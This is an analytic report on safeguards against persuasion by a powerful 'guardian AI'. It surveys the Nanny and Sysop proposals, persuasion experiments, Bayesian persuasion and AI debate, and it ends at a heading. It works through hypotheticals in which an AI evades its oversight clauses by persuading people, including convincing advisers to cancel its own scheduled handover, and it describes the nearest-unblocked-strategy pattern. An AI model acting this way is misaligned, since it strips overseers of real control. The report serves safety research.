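# Institutional safeguards on argumentative influence by a powerful AI

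## What is a guardian AI, and why might it argue instead of using force?

A guardian AI is a very capable artificial intelligence with narrow authority. It may intervene to prevent catastrophes, such as the release of an engineered plague, but must otherwise leave people alone. Writers on AI safety have sketched such systems since at least 2001, mostly as a way for humanity to survive a period of dangerous technology without handing every decision to a computer. Their sketches include limits on what the AI may do to people, but much less about what it may say to them.

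Forbidding an AI to force decisions on people leaves a large gap, because the AI can still try to persuade everyone to accept them, and a good enough persuader might get most of what it could have got by force. Institutional safeguards on argumentative influence are rules meant to narrow this gap. They cover who must answer the AI, what it must disclose, when and to whom it may speak, and which arguments it may use. The person or body the AI is trying to convince is called the hearer.

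### The AI Nanny and the Sysop

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a concrete version of the idea. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage with it, and that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably treat humanity well. As a stopgap, he proposed a mildly superhuman AI, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. It would keep things under control for up to 200 years while humanity worked out what it wanted, then hand control to a more intelligent successor. The later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that permanently prevents vastly superhuman AI.

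Goertzel's nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread those goals. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything whose outcome "a strong majority of humans" would reject if they heard of the plan beforehand. Only this last restraint ties the nanny's conduct to what the public wants. The nanny would also have ambitious mandates, which would give it plenty to argue for: to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do the rest of its job.

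When critics asked how anyone could specify the goals on the list precisely, Goertzel answered that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution. He pointed to the open-mindedness clause, but admitted that the machine might misinterpret that too. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully friendly AI, in which case the stopgap would save little work.

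Ten years before Goertzel, Yudkowsky described a grander guardian in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People may ask it for whatever they like within a few citizenship rules. It won't kill someone on request, give anyone more than their share of the solar system's resources, or upgrade anyone's mind against their will. Yudkowsky thought one such system safer than many independent superintelligences because, sooner or later, one of the many would be an aggressor that swallows its neighbours, or a tyrant that tortures captive minds behind defences nobody can break.

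Yudkowsky also insisted that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". A man who hated interference could do as he pleased with his own property and never notice the Sysop, but if he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, the operation would fail.

Both designs depend on what people want. Goertzel's AI is restrained by the opposition of a majority, and Yudkowsky's by the will of the individual. Neither Goertzel's clauses nor Yudkowsky's examples of citizenship rules address the AI talking to people. Yudkowsky expected the presence of friendly AIs at roughly human level to make political discussions less biased, especially once they had a reputation for fairness. That may be right, but people would also have learned to believe what such an AI says.

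### Satisfying the majority clause by changing the majority

Suppose a guardian AI under Goertzel's clauses concludes that every private gene-synthesis laboratory must close. Goertzel put no figure on "a strong majority", so assume it means two-thirds. Suppose also that 70 per cent of people would oppose the closure if they knew it was coming.

1. The AI checks its plan against the clause. Seventy per cent is above the threshold, so it may not go ahead.
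2. It now has two ways forward. It can alter the plan until fewer people mind, which is presumably what Goertzel had in view. Or it can keep the plan and work on the people who mind.
3. It makes its case, in broadcasts and in private conversations. It threatens nobody and, let us say, tells no lies.
4. Opposition falls to 64 per cent.
5. The AI checks again, finds no strong majority against the closure, and shuts the laboratories while 64 per cent of humanity still objects.

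The AI had to move only four people in a hundred from opposed to undecided to bring opposition below two-thirds. The clause also doesn't specify when opinion should be measured, so an opinion people form after months of listening to the AI counts as much as the one they held before it spoke.

A defender of Goertzel could reply that the campaign is itself an action, and that people might well oppose it if they knew of it in advance. This reply seems good if the campaign is secret but weaker if it is open, because most people do not object to hearing a case, and it would be odd to oppose a result in which some people heard the arguments and changed their minds. The test is also difficult because the AI has to apply it. The AI must predict how people would react if they knew of an action in advance, which may never happen, and their reaction depends a good deal on how someone describes the action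 to them.

The open-mindedness clause, which is meant to let people correct the AI, has the same weakness. Goertzel called the 200-year term a somewhat arbitrary number. If the AI agreed, it could convince a group of intelligent, thoughtful people that the handover would be a mistake. They would then suggest in good faith that the AI had misread its mandate to step down, and the AI would have to consider their suggestion even though the opinion behind it was originally its own.

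A guardian AI need not be malicious to try to persuade people. If it sincerely wants to prevent a plague and believes that the laboratories must close, but cannot use force to close them, it has every reason to argue for closing them.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers call this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. When an action is forbidden, a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal tends to find the closest permitted substitute. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. As the AI grows smarter, it thinks of giving people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise a whole schedule of drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise forcibly drugging people with any chemical, so it plans to build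 a separate machine to do it, and after that to pay humans to do it. When the programmers finally rule out every kind of involuntary drugging, the AI starts planning an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

In this scenario, the AI turns to persuasion after its programmers have blocked the use of force. Suppose the programmers dislike the AI's highest-scoring option, *X*, and add a penalty that covers it. Whatever made *X* score well usually makes similar options score well too, so the new top option is often one that resembles *X* as closely as the penalty allows. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that this substitute may be just as dangerous as the original.

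Arbital gives three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal. The domain must be too complex for anyone to list every option similar to a forbidden one, as human society is, unlike noughts and crosses. The AI must also lack an exact statement of what its designers value. A chess program has one because it can identify a won position, so nobody needs to patch its idea of good play move by move. A guardian AI with a mandate to protect billions of people would probably meet all three.

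Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that sensible people won't build a machine to maximise one thing and forbid only a list of bad ways of getting it. He argued that such a design looks doomed for many reasons, so the problem is a reason to doubt the design more than advanced AI in general. The objection is reasonable, and a guardian whose restraint came from what it wanted would not look for gaps in its rules. But people want external rules for a guardian because they are unsure what it wants. Anyone who proposes to forbid one way of convincing people therefore has to ask what the closest permitted way would be.

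### Coercion, persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes coercion from persuasion. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of physical harm. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist, and it can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, and is likely to damage the quality or independence of the person's decision. It includes deception, and can include playing on someone's emotions even if they end up with no false belief.

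Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. In this report, the word has a wider meaning, because a guardian AI could get its way with good arguments as easily as with bad ones. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them, whether by good reasons or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess.

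The line between the two is blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for the health benefits of exercise while shaming a client about his body. The client trains more, but even he may not know whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded him. They concede that the distinction "is hard to sustain in practice".

One way to address this is to measure the method and the effect separately. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in nine studies with 10,101 participants, recording both how often a model used manipulative cues and how much it influenced people. One condition gave the model a covert goal and told it which manipulative cues to use. Another gave it only the covert goal. A control group read static information cards instead of talking to a model. The goal-only condition is closer to a guardian's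 situation, where nobody instructs the AI to manipulate people but it might do so anyway because manipulation helps it achieve its goal.

Even a perfectly effective ban on manipulation would still allow rational persuasion. In the gene-synthesis example, the majority clause failed even though the AI told no lies.

### How persuasive is AI now?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a leading language model or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the researchers could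 subtract any change caused just by answering twice.

The human persuaders included winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. The AI still beat the elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points and the canvassers by 5.9. The gap for debaters depends on the comparison. Compared with the AI in their own study, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 after practising with a tool that let them spar with the AI that had beaten them. The humans did no better when they relied on stories, shared values or attentive listening instead of facts.

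A percentage point here is one point on the 0–100 scale. Canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI therefore moved them nearly 13. Someone who started at 40 would finish, on average, at about 47 after talking to a canvasser and about 53 after talking to the AI. The 6-point gap is a difference in average movement, not the share of people who changed sides. A few people may have moved a lot while many didn't move at all, and the number who cross from "against" to "for" depends on how many began near the middle. For example, a 13-point shift would move someone at 45 past the midpoint but leave someone at 20 still opposed.

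The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had run fundraising for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it can make, since an AI slowed to human speed and message length did no better than the coached debaters. Most of the shift in attitudes had also faded when the researchers asked again months later.

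In October 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a more sceptical view. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, placed present systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional, well short of peak human ability and further still from superhuman ability. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include mass messaging, capturing attention, building relationships and reshaping what everybody takes for granted, and fifteen minutes on an assigned topic tests little of that. The donations were also only fractions of a pound. Most importantly, if AIs persuaded at a professional level or better, their influence should be more visible in the world than it is.

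Linch acknowledges that this last argument rests on an overall impression, and some of the evidence points the other way. In OpenAI's own tests, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments, written in the style of a Reddit debating forum, at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. When researchers in Zurich secretly used the same model on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile, posing as a trauma counsellor, among others. Ethical rules probably limit what a persuader can do in laboratory studies. Experiments may therefore understate how skilled AI can be at persuasion, even if they overstate its influence in the world.

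AI persuasion appears to depend on getting people's attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through open persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for persuasive AI at work outside such studies and found no evidence of it. Tadepalli's explanation is much the same, that AIs can't make people listen even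 if they can win the debate.

A guardian AI might be able to get people's attention. Goertzel's AI nanny is connected to people's homes and cars and has a workforce that includes teacher robots. A public that relied on it to prevent catastrophes would have good reason to listen to it. The effect of one open conversation is therefore a better guide to its influence than the effect of eight weeks of hints. No current system holds such a position, and Linch estimates that none has superhuman persuasive skill either. The following six safeguards are meant for a persuader that has both.

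- Whenever the guardian AI argues for a position, an opposing advocate, human or machine, must argue against it before the same hearers.
- The AI must disclose which conclusion it is trying to bring about and how, which goes further than a notice that the speaker is an AI.
- The AI may speak on a question only when someone asks it to.
- The AI may address everyone with the same message but may not approach chosen people privately.
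- The AI may use only arguments that its hearers are able to check.
- The AI may deliver only so many words or claims in a given time, and may return to a subject only so often.

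## What would it mean to cap a persuader's power?

None of these six safeguards is likely to be perfect. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) reviewed four possible responses to persuasive AI (banning it, making it identify itself, requiring it to be truthful, and legal remedies) and concluded that none would be airtight. An imperfect rule can still be worth having if the influence it lets through stays small. But a guardian AI's skill may keep growing after the rules are written, so the most important test of a safeguard is how much influence it would let through if the persuader were far better than any that exists today.

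### Caps and discounts

Suppose a rule halves an AI's influence. If the AI could otherwise move people by 12 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the best systems did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the rule leaves 6 points. That is slightly less than the professional canvassers achieved, and most people would probably call the rule a success. If a later AI could move people by 60 points, the same rule would leave 30, more than twice what the earlier AI could do without the rule.

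A rule like this is a discount, because it removes some fraction of the AI's influence and the rest still grows with the AI's skill. A cap is a limit that does not rise with skill, so a cap of 6 points would leave 6 points in both cases.

Discounts can still be useful. If persuasive power doubled every two years, a rule that halved it would set the AI back two years, giving people time to find a better safeguard. A discount can even work like a cap if the fraction it removes keeps growing. To hold the AI to 6 points, a rule would have to remove half of a 12-point effect but nine-tenths of a 60-point effect, so some part of the safeguard would have to improve along with the AI.

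Some caps are high. The scale itself is a cap, but it still lets someone who starts at 40 rise by 60 points. Even a low cap may allow too much influence, since moving four people in a hundred was enough in the gene-synthesis example.

### When is being convinced evidence?

A safeguard that only reduced how far an AI shifts people's beliefs would weaken true warnings and clever falsehoods alike. Asking what a hearer can infer from having been convinced by an AI helps to distinguish the two.

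Her prior is the probability she gives a claim before she receives some piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. With beliefs written as odds, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

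Someone who gives a claim a 20 per cent chance puts the odds at 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent.

A hearer can treat her own change of mind as evidence about whether the AI's claim is true. Suppose the AI argues that the gene-synthesis laboratories must close, and convinces her. If it had a 0.9 probability of convincing her if the laboratories really had to close, and 0.3 if they didn't, the ratio is 3, which justifies raising her confidence from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. If both probabilities were 0.9, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 50 per cent even if she feels certain, because she would have felt just as certain if the claim were false.

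Greater skill can make this worse. Suppose an AI's chance of convincing the hearer rises from 0.9 to 0.99 when the claim is true and from 0.3 to 0.95 when it is false. The ratio between the two chances then drops from 3 to about 1.04. A failure to convince her would be informative, because it would be five times as likely if the claim were false, but she would hardly ever see one.

All this assumes that the AI would argue for closure whether or not closure was necessary. If it argued only for conclusions it had honestly found to be true, the fact that it was arguing for closure would be evidence that closure was necessary. But the hearer would then be trusting the AI's honesty and judgement, and the AI could have stated its conclusion without arguing for it.

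Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured something close to these two rates in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either a human with a financial incentive or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 per cent when it argued for the wrong one, a ratio of about 1.9. For human persuaders the rates were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent, a ratio of about 2.4. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, but because its ratio was lower, a quiz taker's acceptance of its answer was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

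Even 1.9 makes the result look better than it was, because many of the quiz takers already knew the answers. People who worked alone chose the right answer 70.2 per cent of the time and the wrong one 29.8 per cent, a ratio of about 2.4. So a person's agreement with Claude was a slightly worse guide to the truth than their own unaided choice would have been.

On murkier questions the average ratio may be close to 1, meaning that an AI moves people about as far towards false beliefs as towards true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking. In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6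 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it, so a very large change of mind was better evidence than a mild one that the AI had argued for the truth.

An AI's power to persuade depends on the rules it follows as well as its skill. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them stayed at about 11. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the AI ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Carro and colleagues (2025) report another asymmetry in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment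 with Their Own Beliefs*. This advantage would push the ratio above 1 if an AI's beliefs were mostly true, but it would also make the AI more convincing when it was sincerely mistaken.

### Can a persuader make arguments worthless?

The philosopher Ari Deller takes this worry further in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026). Roughly, a belief is warranted when its holder has good enough grounds for it. An undercutting defeater is a discovery that removes those grounds without showing that the belief is false. For example, if a thermometer reads 20 degrees and you then learn that its needle is stuck, the room may still be at 20 degrees, but the thermometer no longer gives you any reason to think so.

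Deller argues that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such AI will not be reliably truthful. If both claims are right, a convincing argument becomes a poor sign that its conclusion is true. Once highly persuasive AI arguments are common, people lose warrant for the beliefs they form through argument, even the true ones. A speaker who could argue convincingly for anything would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the stuck needle. Deller adds that such AI may encourage motivated reasoning, since people could get an excellent case for anything they want to believe.

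One objection is that people will notice if an AI becomes unreliable. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, criticises pessimists for expecting trust in AI to remain high while its reliability collapses, when people would more likely come to trust it less. The quiz experiment supports him. After an episode in which Claude argued for a wrong answer while the quiz taker stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right one, people followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues found no such drop after the same experience with a human. If trust follows reliability in this way, people can keep learning from reliable systems.

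But the quiz takers could catch Claude out because they sometimes knew the answer. Nobody knows in advance whether the laboratories must close, and if they close and no plague follows, the AI will look right whether it was or not. Distrust also doesn't restore what Deller thinks people would lose, because someone who sensibly ignores an unreliable persuader avoids its falsehoods but misses its true warnings.

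A better reply is that hearers can check an argument instead of relying on how convincing it feels. Someone who checks a mathematical proof line by line has reasons to accept it that don't depend on the AI's eloquence, because an invalid step stays invalid however well the AI presents it. This reply seems right, but it applies only to arguments that people can check.

McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks some worries about persuasive AI are overblown and that the main danger is a few powerful actors dominating the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. A guardian AI might dominate it alone. Even if each of its arguments were only moderately convincing, it could supply most of the arguments people heard, including those they later repeated to each other without knowing their source.

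### The prosecutor and the judge

So far the persuader's only limit has been its own skill, but economic theory contains a limit that skill can't raise. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Both start out thinking it is 30 per cent likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and why.

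If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If he runs an investigation that reveals the truth every time, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He can do better with a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants test positive.
- Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 test positive and 40 test negative.
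- The judge therefore sees 60 positive results. Half of these defendants are guilty, so her posterior is exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60.

The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and still convicts 60 per cent of them, without believing anything false about the evidence. The prosecutor has made the evidence as weak as he could while keeping it strong enough to convict. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3, which is just enough to turn prior odds of guilt of 3 to 7 into even odds.

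He can't get beyond 60 per cent. A hearer who updates correctly can't expect evidence to raise her belief on average, because if she did, she would already hold the higher belief. Her posteriors must therefore average out to her prior. In the example, 60 cases at 0.5 and 40 cases at 0 average 0.3. Now call the prior *p*, the threshold for action *t*, and the probability of persuading her *c*. When she acts, her posterior is at least *t*, and when she doesn't, it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least *c* × *t*, and since the average equals *p*:

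*c* ≤ *p* / *t*

For the judge, that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. (If the prior is already above the threshold, she acts without any persuasion.)

This formula doesn't include the persuader's skill, so the ceiling holds however skilled he is. Lying doesn't raise it either, because a judge who knows the prosecutor might lie gives his statements less weight. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same judge, including games in which he may lie or hide information. The threshold also limits the judge's mistakes. If she convicts only when she is at least 50 per cent sure of guilt, on average at most half of her convictions can be wrong.

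How low the cap is depends on the question. If a legislature thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the laboratories will cause a plague, and would close them at 50 per cent, a persuader can get it to close them at most 20 per cent of the time. But because a plague would be so harmful, a sensible legislature might act on a much smaller probability. If it starts at 5 per cent and would act at 6, the cap is 83 per cent. A guardian AI would mostly argue about catastrophes, where people should act on small probabilities, so its cap would often be high.

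The prosecutor in the model also cannot change what the judge values. A guardian, however, could argue about values as well as facts. If it convinced the judge that acquitting a guilty person was much worse than she had thought, she might lower her threshold for conviction from 0.5 to 0.3, and would then convict everyone without any evidence.

### Hearers the ceiling does not protect

Unlike most people, the judge knows how the prosecutor produced the evidence and updates on it correctly. Without that knowledge, the cap disappears. If she wrongly believed that his test never pointed to an innocent person, he could use a test that pointed to everybody, and she would convict all 100 defendants. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) similarly distinguishes sophisticated hearers from naive ones. If one thing really affects another, nobody can persuade a sophisticated hearer that the two are unconnected,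 but a naive hearer may come to believe it when the persuader debunks a mistaken detail in her picture of the causes and offers a tidy replacement.

A hearer who knows how reliable every message is can also be misled if she treats coordinated messages as independent. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, consider a persuader who wants a hearer to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one of two equally likely answers. With a single message that is right two-thirds of the time, the persuader succeeds a third of the time. With three messages, the persuader can arrange for all three to be right half the time, and for one to be right and two wrong the other half. Each message is still right two-thirds of the time, so no single source's record would look odd to her. But half the time she counts two seemingly independent messages for the wrong answer against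 one for the right answer, and ends up two-thirds sure of the wrong one.

With ten messages, the persuader fools the hearer two-thirds of the time, and with enough messages, almost always. Levy and her co-authors present this as a worst case, in which the hearer suspects no coordination. A hearer who knew how the persuader had coordinated the three messages would never be fooled, because she could work out the answer from the pattern of votes. A guardian AI that spoke through many apparently separate channels could come close to this worst case.

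Stubbornness protects a judge less when the persuader can send repeated messages. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) studies a judge who moves only halfway from her old belief to the correct new one. She starts with a 25 per cent belief in guilt and convicts at 50 per cent. A prosecutor could get a judge who updated correctly to convict at most half the time. With one message, he can get the stubborn judge to convict only a third of the time. But after proof of innocence, when a correct updater would drop to zero and stay there, the stubborn judge still gives guilt a 12.5 per cent chance, so the prosecutor can keep sending evidence until some of it happens to favour conviction.

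Repetition therefore raises the prosecutor's success rate above a third, though Azrieli and Das show that it can't pass 0.625. When the defendant is innocent, her belief can't on average end above 0.25, so it reaches 0.5 at most half the time. Even if the prosecutor convicts every guilty defendant, his overall success rate is at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Her bias raises the cap on his success without removing it, whereas there is no cap when a hearer ignores coordination.

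Ordinary people are probably a mixture of these hearers. They rarely know what an AI looked into before it spoke or which true facts it left out, and Costello and colleagues observe that people can't check claims mid-conversation. Safeguards might therefore help people reach the ceiling, but nobody should assume they have already reached it.

### Four questions for each safeguard

1. What does the rule bound? It might limit how far the AI can move each person, which conclusions it can argue for, or how many people it can reach. It might also bound only falsehoods, which would not have stopped the prosecutor, who reported every result honestly and still convicted 30 innocent people out of 70.
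2. Does the bound hold as the persuader's skill rises? If what remains grows with skill, the rule is a discount, however impressive it looks when researchers test it on current systems.
3. What does the rule leave open? For an AI that can't move any one person very far, the nearest unblocked strategy may be to reach more people. For one that can't lie, it may be to choose its facts carefully.
4. What does the rule cost? When Claude argued for the right answers in the quiz, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 82.4 per cent. A rule that halved its influence in both directions would presumably have lost about half of that gain, and a guardian AI that can't convince anyone of a real danger is not much of a guardian.

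## Would a mandatory opposing advocate cancel the AI's influence?

Under this safeguard, the guardian AI could argue for closing the gene-synthesis laboratories only if someone else argued for keeping them open, to the same audience and at the same length. If the two advocates are equally good, their skill should cancel out and leave the audience to decide on the merits. Courts hear both sides for much the same reason. A true warning would still have an advantage over a false one, which a rule that simply halved the AI's influence could not offer.

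Whether an opposing advocate would cancel the AI's influence depends mostly on the opponent. Economists have shown that a rival can bring out facts that one side would rather hide, but their results assume conditions that a guardian AI might well violate. Experiments suggest that debate between AIs helps people find the truth, but in the most useful recent experiment both debaters were the same model.

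### How rivals bring out facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can depend on people who are trying to influence her. In their model, interested parties can withhold facts but can't forge them, because the information is verifiable. A sophisticated decision-maker may not need a second advocate if she knows what a party wants and which facts it could have shown her, because she can then assume that whatever it left out hurts its case. If a car dealer doesn't mention the mileage, for example, she can infer that it is probably high.

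Competition does not generally protect a naive decision-maker, who takes what she sees at face value, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a legislature is about to close laboratories that ought to stay open. Anyone who would lose by the closure and can prove that the laboratories are safe will produce the proof, and the legislature will change its mind. If it is about to leave dangerous laboratories open, someone on the other side who can prove the danger will do so, and the legislature will again reach the right decision even though it believes everyone.

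This strong result holds only if every possible mistake would hurt someone who has the evidence to correct it. The argument fails if only the guardian AI knows a relevant fact, or if a mistake suits both advocates.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may do better than one neutral investigator. Suppose the legislature can reward an investigator only according to what it decides. If she finds equally strong evidence for and against closure, the legislature does nothing, just as if she had found neither. So once she has evidence for one side, she has no reason to look for evidence for the other, and some reason to hide any she finds. Two investigators who each earn a reward when the decision goes their way both have a reason to keep looking. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that the decision-maker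 in this model can commit to paying by outcome. An opposing advocate would therefore have to gain whenever the guardian lost the argument, and a fixed fee for turning up would not be enough.

### When rivals reveal less

Adding advocates does not always produce more information. In *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies. Each drug has a one-in-five chance of suiting any given patient, and each company can either reveal exactly whom its drug suits or reveal nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to suit them.

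If both companies keep quiet, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one reveals, it sells to the 20 per cent whom its drug suits, while its silent rival sells to 40 per cent. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent. Both would gain if they both revealed, but each sells more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so the patients learn nothing. If the companies merged, they would tell patients everything.

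Competition backfires here because each company can provide facts only about its own drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competing advocates never leave hearers with less information than colluding ones would, whatever the advocates want, if each advocate alone can supply any further information that the whole group could. Without this condition, competition makes things worse when advocates have certain interests. Even with it, competing advocates might reveal different facts from colluding ones instead of more, and the proof assumes that hearers see the results of every investigation directly.

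In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye report a laboratory experiment in which two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did. But a guardian AI could easily have information that its opponent lacks. Goertzel's AI nanny, for example, has worldwide surveillance, and an opponent without the same data could not supply what the nanny left out. A mandatory advocate would therefore need access to everything the guardian knows about the question.

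Adding a right to question the guardian could make decisions worse. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. In the model, when one party can also cross-examine the other to persuade the court that the other is withholding evidence, the court's decisions get worse without appropriate safeguards.

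### Debates between AI systems

In these models, evidence needs no interpretation once somebody has produced it, so eloquence makes no difference. AI debate is meant to handle opponents who can also argue well. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe it as intended for cases where people find it hard to judge how good an AI's solution is. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and the AIs learn from the result. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

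*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large piece of software, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The argument narrows to which version of that library is installed, which the judge can check quickly without understanding the rest of the program. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge could settle far harder questions this way than she could alone, though they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

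Early experiments gave some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debate helped judges find the right answers, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But the judges had a lot to learn from debaters who could read the stories. Later experiments in which the debaters had no such advantage found no consistent benefit over letting judges answer on their own.

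*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent test. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about scientific subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general subject. Some participants picked the statement that seemed right, read a three-round debate, and picked again. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, writing at most 100 words a round. Other participants questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

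Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who questioned a single advocate, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. The single advocate still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

The headline gain is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. Readers of a debate also still chose the false statement more than four times in ten. The pattern of switching is better evidence. After a debate, 21 per cent of people moved from the false statement to the true one and only 4 per cent moved the other way. With a single advocate, 20 per cent moved towards the truth and 22.5 per cent moved away from it.

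Combining several people's judgements helped. When the researchers had participants vote in groups of three, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Letting participants discuss the debate added nothing. AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A legislature that asked an AI to judge the guardian's debates might lose the benefit seen with human judges.

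### Flaws that nobody can find

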